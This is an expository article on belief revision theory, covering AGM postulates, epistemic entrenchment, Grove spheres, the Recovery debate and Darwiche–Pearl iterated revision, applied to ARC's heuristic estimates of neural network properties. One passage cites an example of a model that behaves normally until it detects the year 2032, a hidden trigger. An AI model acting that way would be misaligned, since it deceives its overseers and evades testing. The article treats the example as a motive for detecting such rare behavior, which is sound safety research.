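# Belief revision and the updating of estimates: AGM, iterated revision and heuristic arguments about neural networks

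## Beliefs, estimates and arguments about a network

Belief revision is the study of how a reasoner should change its beliefs when it receives new information, especially information that contradicts what it already believes. It became a subject of its own in the mid-1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) traces it to programmers' methods for updating databases and philosophers' attempts to say when a change of mind is rational. The standard theory, AGM, comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson and is named after their initials.

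A much newer practice resembles belief revision. Someone uses a neural network's internal structure to estimate a number that describes the network, such as how often it produces a certain output. When a colleague points out a feature of the structure that the estimate ignored, they revise the estimate. Much of the work on such estimates comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that wants to use them to detect dangerous behavior in AI systems. Whether the logicians' theory of belief revision describes how these estimates change is an open question.

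### Estimating without sampling

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. The network's hidden units hold the intermediate values. Anyone who has the weights can run the network, so the obvious way to estimate its average output is to run it on random inputs and average the results, which is called Monte Carlo sampling. This method requires no understanding of the network, and its mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/N for N samples.

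Sampling is a poor way to estimate the probability of rare outputs. If an output has probability p, the typical error of an estimate from N samples is about √(p/N), which exceeds p when p is below 1/N. Sampling is then less accurate than guessing zero, as Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how knowing a system's structure can reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a detector flags an output as catastrophic only when three conditions hold together, each with a chance of one in a million, and the structure of the system shows that the three are independent. Then the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling outputs would take roughly 10¹⁸ draws, but someone who knows the structure can estimate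 the probability of each condition separately, with about three million draws in all, and multiply the results.

An event that rare may not be safe to ignore, because the inputs a system receives in use can differ from those in the test. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, uses the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a model almost never misbehaves on today's inputs.

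The other reason to work from the weights is to learn why a value is what it is. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, consider a logic circuit that outputs 1 on each of 1,000 random inputs. They grant that these samples are more convincing evidence about the circuit's average output than a heuristic argument would be, because sampling can't overlook a relevant consideration. But the samples don't explain why the circuit outputs 1, and a copy whose workings a cryptographer had obscured could have produced the same results.

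In an example from ARC, a crude argument from structure suggests that a network's average output is 0, but someone then runs the network on a hundred of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would report an average of 1. ARC wants its kind of estimator to report 100/2ⁿ, which counts the hundred known outputs and leaves the estimate for all the others at 0, because nobody has yet given a structural reason why the unchecked inputs should resemble the checked ones. This is a very poor prediction, but it keeps inference from structure separate from inference from instances, so that when the estimate does reach 1, it is because someone has found the explanation. It is a conjecture that a short explanation always exists. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned as executive director in 2026, says he thinks the conjecture is very likely true, but he gives less than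 even odds that explanations are tractable to find.

So far the method has beaten sampling mainly on untrained networks. Wu and colleagues take a network with random weights and track, layer by layer, how it transforms a description of its input distribution. The description starts with the means of the hidden units, then adds their covariances and higher-order terms that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of the method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. For rare outputs, with compute equivalent to 5,695 samples, the relative error stayed under 30% at probabilities a hundred times too small for that many samples to resolve. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Trained networks remain an open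 problem. As an example, Christiano says he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a simple class of math problems but cannot predict the rate from how the model works.

### Heuristic arguments and the presumption of independence

A heuristic argument is reasoning that supports an estimate without proving it and that further arguments can overturn. Christiano and colleagues want a program that would handle such arguments as a proof checker handles proofs. A proof checker gives no verdict on a statement until it receives a valid proof or disproof. Their program, a heuristic estimator, takes a quantity X and a set S of heuristic arguments and always returns a best guess, G(X | S), even when S is empty. It takes a set because one argument is rarely enough to settle the estimate. If Alice has a reason to think the value is high and Bob has a reason to think it is low, the estimate should reflect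 both. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all the standards they proposed.

The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* uses a sum of twenty digits to show how a heuristic estimator is meant to behave. The digits are the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, each digit counts as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, and the estimate is 90. An argument showing that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and another showing that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. The estimator only combines the arguments it is given and does not compute the remaining eighteen digits itself.

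Those defaults of 4.5 are easy to accept, but the case is harder when a quantity depends on how two things are related. For this, Christiano and colleagues use the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relation between them. If A and B are events with known probabilities and nobody knows how they are connected, the estimated probability that both happen is the product of their probabilities.

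The main illustration of the presumption of independence is the twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. A number chosen at random between 1 and N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The number 2 above it has about the same probability of being prime. Nobody can calculate exactly how often both are prime, but presuming independence gives a probability of 1/(ln N)², and so about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. That count grows without limit as N increases. Presuming that the pairs are also independent of each other gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many, though mathematicians have never proved that there are.

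The same reasoning applied to the pair x and x+1 again gives an estimate of N/(ln N)², or about 5,200 pairs below a million, and again there should be infinitely many with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is divisible by 2, so the only such pair is 2 and 3, and the estimate falls to one once somebody notices this.

For twin primes, divisibility works the other way. If x is an odd prime, then x+2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 partly offsets this. A random number has a 2/3 chance of not being divisible by 3. But a prime x above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2, and if the remainder is 1 then 3 divides x+2, so x+2 has only a 1/2 chance. That multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The number 5 contributes a factor of 15/16, and larger primes contribute factors ever closer to 1. Together, the known corrections raise the original estimate by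 about 30%.

Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways an estimate of this sort can be wrong. One is chance. The heuristic predicts about one twin pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but finding none or several would not be surprising. The other is defeasibility, the possibility that a new consideration changes the estimate. The probability of 1 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1 accounted only for chance, not for divisibility by 2 or anything else people had yet to notice. Textbook conditioning on evidence never lowers a probability of 1, so the revision made after somebody noticed divisibility by 2 cannot have come from such conditioning.

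An estimate can also miss a relation between two parts of a computation, usually one that arises because they share an input. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a small logic circuit with three input bits, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two intermediate values is 1. If every step is treated as independent of the others, each intermediate value is 1 with probability 3/8 and the output is 1 with probability 30/64, a little under one half. The true probability is one quarter, because the two intermediate values depend on a common input and so agree more often than they would if they were independent.

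### Three hidden units

The same thing can happen in a network small enough to follow by hand. Take three hidden units, h1, h2 and h3. Over random inputs each has mean 0 and variance 1, where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The next layer adds them together, and an engineer wants to know X, the variance of the sum, since a large variance means that the sum strays far from its average. The formula is

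X = Var(h1) + Var(h2) + Var(h3) + 2 × [Cov(h1,h2) + Cov(h2,h3) + Cov(h1,h3)]

The covariance of two quantities with mean 0 is the average of their product. It is positive when the two tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.

The engineer starts with no arguments about how the units are related, so she presumes that all three covariances are 0, and the estimate is G(X | ∅) = 3. She has set an alarm for a variance above 3.5, and it does not go off.

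Then a colleague brings argument a, which shows that Cov(h1,h2) = 0.5. This argument could be a simple calculation. If the two units are weighted sums of independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1, then their covariance is the sum of the products of their matching weights, and argument a is that sum written out. The estimate becomes G(X | {a}) = 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4, and the alarm goes off.

Two later arguments, b and c, show that Cov(h2,h3) = −0.4 and Cov(h1,h3) = −0.6 respectively, and each lowers the estimate. All three values can hold in the same network, so none of the arguments refutes another. Each overturns a presumption instead.

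In the wide random networks that Wu and colleagues study, the covariance of two different units in a layer of n units is typically of the order of 1/√n. When n is 256, that is about 0.06, but the layer has 32,640 pairs of units.

### Belief sets and possible worlds

Logicians would represent the engineer's beliefs as a set of sentences, such as "Cov(h1,h2) = 0", "X = 3" and "X is not above 3.5". One sentence is a logical consequence of others if it cannot be false while they are all true. For example, "X = 3" is a consequence of the three unit variances, the three zero covariances and the formula above.

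The same idea can be put in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, in which every sentence is either true or false. For the engineer's purposes, a world is a choice of three covariances. In one world, all three are 0 and X is 3. In another, the first is 0.5, the others are 0 and X is 4. Believing a sentence means ruling out the worlds in which it is false, and a consequence of one's beliefs is any sentence that is true in all the remaining worlds.

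A belief set, written K, is a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. A reasoner with such a set is logically omniscient, meaning that she already believes everything that follows from her beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this idealization clearly unrealistic but useful. It also reports the philosopher Isaac Levi's interpretation, in which a belief set contains what a person is committed to believing, whether or not she has worked it out. The idealization is awkward for the three units because their covariances follow from the weights and the input distribution. If K contains a full description of both, it already contains the conclusions of a, b and c along with the true value of X, and the engineer has nothing to learn from her colleague.

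Suppose K leaves out the weights and contains the three presumptions as beliefs. Adding "Cov(h1,h2) = 0.5" would make K contradict itself, and every sentence follows from a contradiction. The engineer therefore has to give up some beliefs, including "Cov(h1,h2) = 0", but consistency alone does not determine which others. She could keep "X = 3" and conclude that the other two covariances add up to −0.5. To arrive at 4, she has to keep both remaining presumptions and give up "X = 3", along with the belief that kept the alarm silent. The AGM postulates are rules that narrow such choices.

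"X = 3" may also never have been a belief in this sense. An engineer who gives 3 as her best guess, knowing that she has not looked at any covariances, need not believe that X is exactly 3. If she doesn't, argument a does not contradict any belief of hers. The step from 3 to 4 could be a revision of beliefs in the logicians' sense, a change of degree, or a fresh calculation. Each of these accounts can be made to yield 4, so argument a alone cannot decide between them. Arguments b and c, and the order in which they arrive, are a harder test of all three.

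On the qualitative view, the engineer believed that X was 3, accepted a sentence that conflicted with this, and replaced the old belief with a new one. On the graded view, she spread her confidence over many possible values of X from the beginning, and argument a shifted the weight among them. On the recomputation view, she kept only her set of arguments from one step to the next. That set grew from ∅ to {a}, and she computed the new estimate from it without using the old one.

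## The qualitative view: AGM revision of a belief set

The qualitative view is most convincing if the beliefs the engineer revises are her assumptions about the network, such as "Cov(h1,h2) = 0". The estimate of X then changes only because she recalculates it from the new assumptions, and a theory of belief revision has to explain how she chooses which assumptions to keep.

AGM describes three operations on a belief set K. Expansion adds a sentence p to K along with everything that then follows, so that K+p = Cn(K ∪ {p}), where Cn(A) is the set of all logical consequences of the sentences in A. Contraction, written K÷p, removes p and as much else as necessary so that the rest no longer implies p. Revision, written K*p, adds p and removes enough of K to keep the result consistent.

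### The postulates

Konieczny explains in *Dynamics of Beliefs* that the rules for revision rest on three principles: the reasoner accepts the new information, keeps her beliefs consistent, and changes them as little as possible. The AGM postulates make these principles precise. In the table, ¬p means "not p", p∧q means "p and q", ∈ means "is a member of" and ⊆ means "is contained in". The first six postulates are basic and the last two are supplementary.

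| Postulate | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K*p = Cn(K*p) | The new belief set contains all its own consequences. |
| Success | p ∈ K*p | The reasoner believes the new sentence. |
| Inclusion | K*p ⊆ K+p | She acquires no belief that does not follow from p and her old beliefs together. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K*p = K+p | If p is compatible with K, she adds it and gives up nothing. |
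| Consistency | K*p is consistent if p is | Only a self-contradictory input can make her beliefs contradictory. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K*p = K*q | The wording of the input makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | K*(p∧q) ⊆ (K*p)+q | Learning p and q together gives her no belief that she would lack after revising by p and then adding q. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K*p, then (K*p)+q ⊆ K*(p∧q) | If q is compatible with her beliefs after revising by p, learning both together gives her everything that the two steps would. |

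Suppose the engineer learns that Cov(h1,h2) is not 0 but has no opinion about whether it is positive or negative. If she then learns that it is positive, the supplementary postulates require her to end up with the same beliefs as if she had learned both facts at once.

Many different revision functions satisfy the postulates, as Delgrande, Peppas and Woltran stress in *General Belief Revision*. With one drastic function, whenever new information contradicts the reasoner's beliefs, she discards them all and keeps only the new sentence and its consequences. An engineer who did this on hearing argument a would believe that Cov(h1,h2) = 0.5 and have no opinion about the other two covariances, so she could not calculate X. She needs something beyond the postulates to guide her choice of revision function.

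### Removing before adding

The usual way to construct a revision is to break it into a contraction and an expansion. The formula is the Levi identity, named after Isaac Levi:

K*p = (K÷¬p)+p

To revise by "Cov(h1,h2) = 0.5", the engineer first removes its negation, "Cov(h1,h2) is not 0.5", along with her belief that the covariance is 0, which implies that negation. She then adds the new sentence. She can't add it first and restore consistency afterwards. Everything follows from a contradiction, so there is only one contradictory belief set, and nobody could work out from it what she used to believe.

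The Harper identity, K÷p = K ∩ (K*¬p), conversely defines contraction in terms of revision. When an agent removes p, she keeps the old beliefs that she would still hold if she learned that p was false.

Contraction has six basic postulates of its own. The result contains all its own consequences (Closure) and nothing that was not in K (Inclusion, K÷p ⊆ K). It does not contain p, unless p is a logical truth (Success). If p was not in K, nothing changes (Vacuity), and equivalent sentences have the same effect (Extensionality). The sixth is Recovery:

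K ⊆ (K÷p)+p

If the reasoner removes p and then puts it back, she regains everything she believed before.

Two supplementary postulates deal with removing a conjunction. Under Conjunctive overlap, (K÷p) ∩ (K÷q) ⊆ K÷(p∧q), so a belief that survives the removal of p alone and the removal of q alone also survives the removal of p∧q. Under Conjunctive inclusion, if p ∉ K÷(p∧q), then K÷(p∧q) ⊆ K÷p, so if removing the conjunction removes p, every belief that survives also survives the removal of p alone.

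Rott (1991), in *Two Methods of Constructing Contractions and Revisions of Knowledge Systems*, points out that the Levi identity reduces revision to contraction but leaves the real problem, how to contract, unsolved.

### Selecting among the largest subsets

In a smaller example, an observer believes that h1 and h2 are uncorrelated (u) and that h2 and h3 are uncorrelated (v), and has no beliefs about other matters. She then learns that u and v are not both true. By the Levi identity, she has to remove u∧v from her beliefs and then add its negation.

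She wants to lose as little as possible, so she looks for the largest subsets of K that do not imply u∧v. Logicians call these subsets remainders and write K⊥p for the set of all remainders when the sentence to remove is p. If the language can express only u, v and their combinations, the observer has three of them:

- the consequences of u
- the consequences of v
- the consequences of "u and v are either both true or both false"

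Adding any further member of K to one of these would bring back u∧v.

Choosing a single remainder retains too much, although it seems to follow from the aim of losing as little as possible. Rott and Pagnucco (1997) explain in *Severe Withdrawal (and Recovery)* that a reasoner who contracts this way and then adds the new sentence ends up with an opinion on every question her language can express. If the observer could also express "Cov(h1,h3) is positive" but had never considered it, merely learning that u and v are not both true would make her believe either that sentence or its negation.

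Keeping only what all the remainders have in common discards too much. In the observer's case only logical truths survive, so after the revision she believes only the new sentence and its consequences, just as in the drastic revision.

The AGM solution, partial meet contraction, lies between the two. A selection function γ picks out the best remainders, and the reasoner keeps what those have in common:

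K÷p = ⋂γ(K⊥p)

An observer who prefers to keep v selects the second remainder on the list. Once she adds the new information, she believes v and disbelieves u. If she is equally attached to u and v, she selects the first two remainders. Both contain the belief that at least one of u and v is true, and from this and the new information, she concludes that exactly one is true.

Gärdenfors had developed the postulates for contraction, while Alchourrón and Makinson had studied contractions that keep a single remainder. In *On the logic of theory change*, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) combined these lines of work in a representation theorem, a proof that a set of postulates and a method of construction define exactly the same operations. A contraction satisfies the six basic postulates if and only if it is a partial meet contraction. It also satisfies the two supplementary postulates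 if and only if the selection comes from a transitive preference, one in which preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C. The Levi identity extends these results to the basic and supplementary postulates for revision.

### Epistemic entrenchment

Few people could compare whole remainders, which are infinite sets of sentences in any rich language. Ordering individual beliefs by how reluctantly one would give them up is more natural. Gärdenfors called this ordering epistemic entrenchment. In his account, beliefs with more explanatory power are more entrenched, so a scientist should usually give up a report of a single observation before a law of nature.

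Write p ≤ q if p is at most as entrenched as q, and p < q if it is less entrenched. The ordering has to satisfy five conditions:

- Transitivity. If p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r.
- Dominance. If p implies q, then p ≤ q. A reasoner can't give up q and keep p.
- Conjunctiveness. Either p ≤ p∧q or q ≤ p∧q. To give up a conjunction, it is enough to give up one part.
- Minimality. If K is consistent, the sentences at the bottom of the ordering are exactly those that are not in K.
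- Maximality. Only logical truths are at the top.

Dominance and Conjunctiveness together make a conjunction exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched part.

In contraction, a belief q in K stays in K÷p if p < p∨q, where p∨q means "p or q". (If p is a logical truth, the reasoner removes nothing.) Since p∨q is false only if p and q are both false, q stays if the reasoner would find it harder to accept that both are false than to accept that p is false.

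Suppose u is less entrenched than v among the observer's beliefs, so that u < v. She has to remove u∧v, which is exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched conjunct, u.

To find out whether v survives, she compares u∧v with "(u∧v) or v", which is logically equivalent to v. Since v is more entrenched than u, it is also more entrenched than u∧v, so v stays.

To find out whether u survives, she compares u∧v with "(u∧v) or u", which is equivalent to u. To survive, u would have to be more entrenched than u∧v, but the two are equally entrenched, so she gives up u.

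She then adds the information that u and v are not both true. Together with v, this implies that u is false. She ends up believing that h2 and h3 are uncorrelated and that h1 and h2 are correlated, the same result as when she selected the remainder that contains v.

Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that a contraction satisfies all eight contraction postulates if and only if it is based on some entrenchment ordering. The ordering can be worked out from a reasoner's behavior. If she gives up p when she has to give up "p and q", then p is at most as entrenched as q.

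Gärdenfors had earlier tried to translate directly between preferences over remainders and orderings of sentences, using a different condition on disjunctions. Rott showed that under this condition, a reasoner who gave up any factual belief would have to give up all of them. Rott replaced the translation with one that works for Gärdenfors and Makinson's later conditions.

### Spheres of worlds

A third construction uses possible worlds. Grove (1988), in *Two modellings for theory change*, arranged the worlds in nested spheres around those in which everything in K is true. The reasoner considers worlds in the inner spheres more plausible than those further out. When she learns p, she moves to the most plausible worlds in which p is true and believes whatever is true in all of them.

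With only u and v to consider, the observer has four worlds. From most to least plausible, her ordering might be:

1. u and v are both true.
2. Only v is true.
3. Only u is true.
4. Neither is true.

At first she believes both u and v because both hold in world 1. The new information rules out world 1 and leaves world 2 as the most plausible, so she now believes v and disbelieves u. The same ordering of worlds makes u less entrenched than v, because u is false in world 2, whereas v is true in every world before world 3.

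Grove's theorem is that a revision satisfies all eight postulates if and only if some such ordering of worlds produces it. In the conditions Delgrande and colleagues list, any two worlds must be comparable, though they may tie, and the most plausible worlds must be exactly those in which all of K is true. If there are infinitely many worlds, then for every consistent sentence there must also be at least one most plausible world among those in which it is true. Grove's original proof contained an error in one direction, and *On An Error In Grove's Proof* gives two repairs.

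Selecting remainders by a transitive preference, ranking sentences by entrenchment and ranking worlds by plausibility are therefore three descriptions of the same class of operations. Someone who accepts all eight postulates is committed to reasoning as if she had such a ranking, and someone who has the ranking will satisfy the postulates. Much of AGM's appeal is that its rules look like plain good sense and are equivalent to a simple picture of how a person changes her mind.

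### The dispute over Recovery

Recovery is the contraction postulate that logicians have argued about most. Some everyday cases support it. Fermé and Hansson (2018), in *Criticism of the Model*, describe someone who believes he has his latchkey on him, stops believing this when he doesn't feel the key in the usual pocket, and finds it half a second later. He then holds the same beliefs as at the start.

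The best-known counterexample to Recovery concerns Cleopatra. A man reads in a book that she had a son and a daughter. A knowledgeable friend tells him that the book is a historical novel, and he stops believing that she had any children. Then he learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. He can reasonably accept this without believing again that she had a son or that she had a daughter, but under Recovery he would have to believe both again.

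The cause is a conditional that AGM contraction cannot remove. Because the man believed that Cleopatra had a son, his belief set contained "if she had a child, she had a son". When he stops believing that she had a child, he has to give up enough beliefs that the rest no longer imply it. But adding the conditional to a set of sentences that does not imply "she had a child" cannot make the set imply it. Every remainder therefore contains the conditional, and so does any intersection of remainders. When he then learns that Cleopatra had a child, his beliefs again imply that she had a son.

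In a second example from Fermé and Hansson, someone believes that x is divisible by 6, and therefore by 2. When she gives up the belief that x is divisible by 2, she also gives up the belief that it is divisible by 6, but she keeps the conditional "if x is divisible by 2, it is divisible by 6". If she then learns that x is divisible by 8, she has to conclude that it is divisible by 24.

The same thing could happen to the engineer. Suppose she has accepted argument a, so she believes that Cov(h1,h2) is 0.5 and that the two units are correlated. She then finds a mistake in the calculation and, having no other reason to think the units are correlated, stops believing that they are. Later a test shows that they are correlated, but not how strongly. Recovery restores her belief in the figure of 0.5 and the estimate of 4, although the only argument for that figure was the faulty one.

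Makinson replied that these examples depend on beliefs that someone holds only because of other beliefs. A belief set does not record such dependence. He argued that Recovery is acceptable for a "naked" theory, one with no information about what justifies what. Hansson answered that real human beliefs always come with justifications, so nobody has reliable intuitions about naked theories. He added that if naked theories provide no intuitive counterexamples to Recovery, they provide no examples that confirm it either.

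The philosopher Stephen Glaister argued that the Cleopatra case misdescribes what the man gives up. In Glaister's view, the man gives up three beliefs at once: that Cleopatra had a son or a daughter, that she had a son or no daughter, and that she had a daughter or no son. The last two are logically equivalent to the troublesome conditionals, since "she had a son or no daughter" means the same as "if she had a child, she had a son". If he gives these up, learning that she had a child no longer restores his belief that she had a son. The case is then no longer a counterexample to the postulate, but the reasoner has to know which conditionals rest on the discredited source, and the belief set does not contain that information.

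A further reply, in *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery*, is that Recovery should hold when all the information comes from one source but need not hold when it comes from several. That would fit the latchkey and Cleopatra examples, as well as the engineer, whose first figure came from a calculation and whose later information came from a test. But it requires her to keep track of sources, which a belief set also leaves out.

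Critics have looked for a weaker postulate to replace Recovery. One candidate, core-retainment, requires only that any belief the reasoner drops should help imply the sentence she is removing. For belief sets, however, core-retainment is equivalent to Recovery given the other basic postulates.

Another option is to change the contraction rule. In Rott and Pagnucco's severe withdrawal, q stays if it is in K and p < q, with no disjunction. This rule is simpler and does not keep the unwanted conditionals. Rott and Pagnucco motivate it by the principle that if a reasoner admits one world as a possibility, she should admit every world she finds at least as plausible. AGM contraction violates this principle because, to stop believing p, the reasoner admits only the most plausible worlds in which p is false and leaves out others that may be more plausible but in which p is true.

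The drawback of severe withdrawal is a property called Expulsiveness, which Rott and Pagnucco themselves call a "bitter pill". For any two beliefs that are not logical truths, removing at least one of them also removes the other. Suppose the observer, with the four worlds ranked as before, wants to suspend judgment about v. An AGM contraction adds world 3 to world 1, and she still believes u, which is true in both. Severe withdrawal also adds world 2, because it is more plausible than world 3. Since u is false in world 2, she loses her belief about h1 and h2 because she had doubts about h2 and h3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a scholar who believes that her car is parked in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She should be able to give up either belief and keep the other, but Expulsiveness does not allow this.

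Fermé, Garapa and Nayak (2024) study "ring withdrawals", whose results lie between those of AGM contraction and severe withdrawal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still lists as an open problem how to define a plausible contraction operation on belief sets that does not satisfy Recovery. Belief bases avoid this problem because they distinguish basic beliefs from those that merely follow from them.

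Severe withdrawal produces exactly the same revisions as AGM contraction. In the Levi identity, the reasoner removes a sentence p and then adds its negation. The conditionals that Recovery preserves have the form "if p, then q", and these follow anyway once she believes that p is false. For example, if the observer learns that v is false, world 3 is the most plausible world left under either method, and she believes u. Recovery causes trouble for estimates only when someone withdraws an argument without a better one to replace it.

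### Revising assumptions instead of numbers

The engineer's case has three covariances instead of two yes-or-no questions. Suppose she treats the unit variances and the formula for X as beyond doubt, and believes each of the three presumptions of zero covariance. To revise these beliefs, she needs a plausibility ordering over worlds.

She can rank worlds by how many of the three presumptions fail in them, with fewer failures making a world more plausible. Among the worlds where a given consistent sentence is true, there is then always at least one with the fewest failures, as Grove's condition for infinitely many worlds requires. A finer ordering, which makes worlds more plausible the closer their covariances are to 0, fails this condition. If she learned only that Cov(h1,h2) is positive, there would be no most plausible world to move to, because 0.01 would be more plausible than 0.1, 0.001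 more plausible than 0.01, and so on without end.

Argument a shows that Cov(h1,h2) = 0.5. Every world in which this holds has at least one failed presumption, and the most plausible has only one. In that world the remaining covariances are 0 and X is 4, so she now believes both. The ordering also explains why she does not keep "X = 3" and conclude that the other two covariances add up to −0.5. She would have to give up at least one more presumption to protect a number that she had calculated from all three.

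She drops "X = 3" because it is false in the most plausible world where Cov(h1,h2) = 0.5, whereas the other two presumptions are true there. Lower entrenchment does not explain the difference, since in this ordering "X = 3" is exactly as entrenched as each presumption. The presumptions, the variances and the formula together imply "X = 3", so by Dominance and Conjunctiveness it must be at least as entrenched as the weakest of them.

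Argument b shows that Cov(h2,h3) = −0.4. If she keeps the conclusion of argument a and her one remaining presumption, she now believes that

X = 3 + 2 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 3.2

and the alarm falls silent. The estimate has gone up and come down again, but no special rule for changing numbers was necessary. Each time, she replaced one false assumption and did the sum again.

AGM revision is designed for cases where new information contradicts something the reasoner fully believed. This is an advantage over ordinary conditioning on evidence, which can never lower a probability of 1. For example, AGM can describe the collapse of the estimate for consecutive primes as the correction of a false belief in independence, without assigning that belief a prior probability. It also shows which assumption changed, which is useful to people who want reasons for an estimate.

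The account is weaker when new information removes an assumption without supplying a replacement value. After her revision in the smaller case, the observer believed that h1 and h2 are correlated but had no figure for their covariance. She therefore had no figure for the variance of the sum either, whereas a heuristic estimator always has to return one. A defender of AGM could fill the gap by making some particular nonzero covariance the most plausible. But then the plausibility ordering has to contain a suitable fallback value for every kind of partial information. Constructing that ordering becomes most of the work of estimating, and the AGM postulates don't help with it.

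Large networks make the problem worse. An engineer who works with a random layer of 256 units does not believe that all 32,640 covariances are exactly 0. If she did believe it, and then learned only that at least one presumption is false, she would have to revise her beliefs. If she ranked worlds by the number of failures, the most plausible remaining worlds would have one failure each. She would conclude that exactly one covariance is not 0, which nobody who understood the network would think. The presumptions can pass for beliefs when there are three units, but thousands of presumptions look more like simplifications that she uses while knowing that many are false.

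The step from 4 to 3.2 also has a gap, because the engineer's original ordering does not produce it. In that ordering, the most plausible world where Cov(h2,h3) = −0.4 still has Cov(h1,h2) = 0, which gives X = 2.2. If she had received both results in a single sentence, the original ordering would have been enough, since the most plausible world with both covariances has Cov(h1,h3) = 0 and X = 3.2. To reach 3.2 in two steps, she needs a new ordering after argument a, in which she would sooner give up a remaining presumption than the 0.5 she has just learned.

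The eight postulates don't guarantee that she will have one. Subexpansion does not apply, because after accepting a she still believes that Cov(h2,h3) is 0, which contradicts b. Superexpansion is satisfied automatically, because adding b to her beliefs would produce a contradiction, from which everything follows. She could forget the 0.5 as soon as she hears b, settle on 2.2, and satisfy every postulate at each step. Fermé and Hansson describe AGM revision in its original form as a "one shot" operation because it gives the reasoner a new belief set but no new ordering for revising it again.

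## Repeated revision: the Darwiche–Pearl postulates and the operators that satisfy them

Once the engineer has accepted argument a, she needs a new plausibility ordering before she can deal with argument b. Booth and Meyer (2006), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, point out that AGM does not specify how to obtain one.

She can't keep the old ordering, because its most plausible world is one where all three covariances are 0, and she no longer believes they are. Her new ordering has to begin with the worlds that fit her new beliefs, but AGM doesn't restrict the order of the others.

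### Why a belief set is not enough

A rule that attaches one ordering to each belief set fails as a simple repair, because it makes people with the same beliefs always revise them in the same way. To see why this is a problem, let p be "h1 and h2 are correlated" and q be "h2 and h3 are correlated". Ann knows only that at least one of p and q is true. Ben knows only that if q is true, so is p. Both then hear that p is true. Since p implies everything either of them knew before, they now have the same belief set, which consists of p and its consequences.

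The report turns out to be wrong, and both learn that p is false. Ann should conclude that q is true, because either p or q had to be, while Ben should conclude that q is false. But a rule that depends only on their belief sets has to give them the same conclusion.

Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, therefore treat revision as an operation on epistemic states. An epistemic state contains the reasoner's beliefs and her conditional beliefs. She conditionally believes q given p if she would believe q after revising by p. Jin and Thielscher (2006), in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, point to a theorem of Gärdenfors and Makinson showing that anyone who accepts the AGM postulates cannot simply add these conditionals to the belief set.

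Darwiche and Pearl also proved that every such state corresponds to an ordering of worlds in which any two worlds are comparable. *On Definite Iterated Belief Revision with Belief Algebras* (2025) still builds on this result. Below, E is an epistemic state, Bel(E) is its belief set, and E\*p is the state after revising E by p.

The AGM postulates carry over to epistemic states almost unchanged, but Booth and Meyer found that Darwiche and Pearl's version of Extensionality was too weak. It allowed a reasoner to respond to p and to "not not p" with the same beliefs but different orderings, so she could draw opposite conclusions about q if she later learned that p was false. Booth and Meyer's stronger version requires equivalent inputs to produce the same ordering.

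### The four postulates

Darwiche and Pearl added four postulates for a reasoner who learns p and then q. Each postulate corresponds to a condition on how learning p may change the ordering. A p-world is a world in which p is true.

| | Postulate | Meaning | Condition on the ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | If q implies p, then Bel(E\*p\*q) = Bel(E\*q) | A more specific input makes an earlier, vaguer one redundant. | Any two p-worlds keep their order. |
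| C2 | If q implies ¬p, then Bel(E\*p\*q) = Bel(E\*q) | If the later input contradicts the earlier one, she ends up as if she had never received the earlier one. | Any two not-p-worlds keep their order. |
| C3 | If p ∈ Bel(E\*q), then p ∈ Bel(E\*p\*q) | If q alone would make her believe p, she also believes p when she has learned p first. | A p-world that is more plausible than a not-p-world stays more plausible. |
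| C4 | If ¬p ∉ Bel(E\*q), then ¬p ∉ Bel(E\*p\*q) | If q alone would not make her reject p, learning p first does not make her reject it either. | A p-world that is at least as plausible as a not-p-world stays at least as plausible. |

Under C1, the engineer who learns that h1 and h2 are correlated and then that their covariance is 0.5 ends with the same beliefs as if she had learned only the covariance. C2 gives the right result for Ann and Ben. Each ends up as if the false report had never arrived, so Ann adds "p is false" to what she originally knew and infers q. Jin and Thielscher credit Freund and Lehmann with noticing that C2 is inconsistent with a version of AGM in which revision depends only on the belief set, and the case of Ann and Ben is an instance of that inconsistency.

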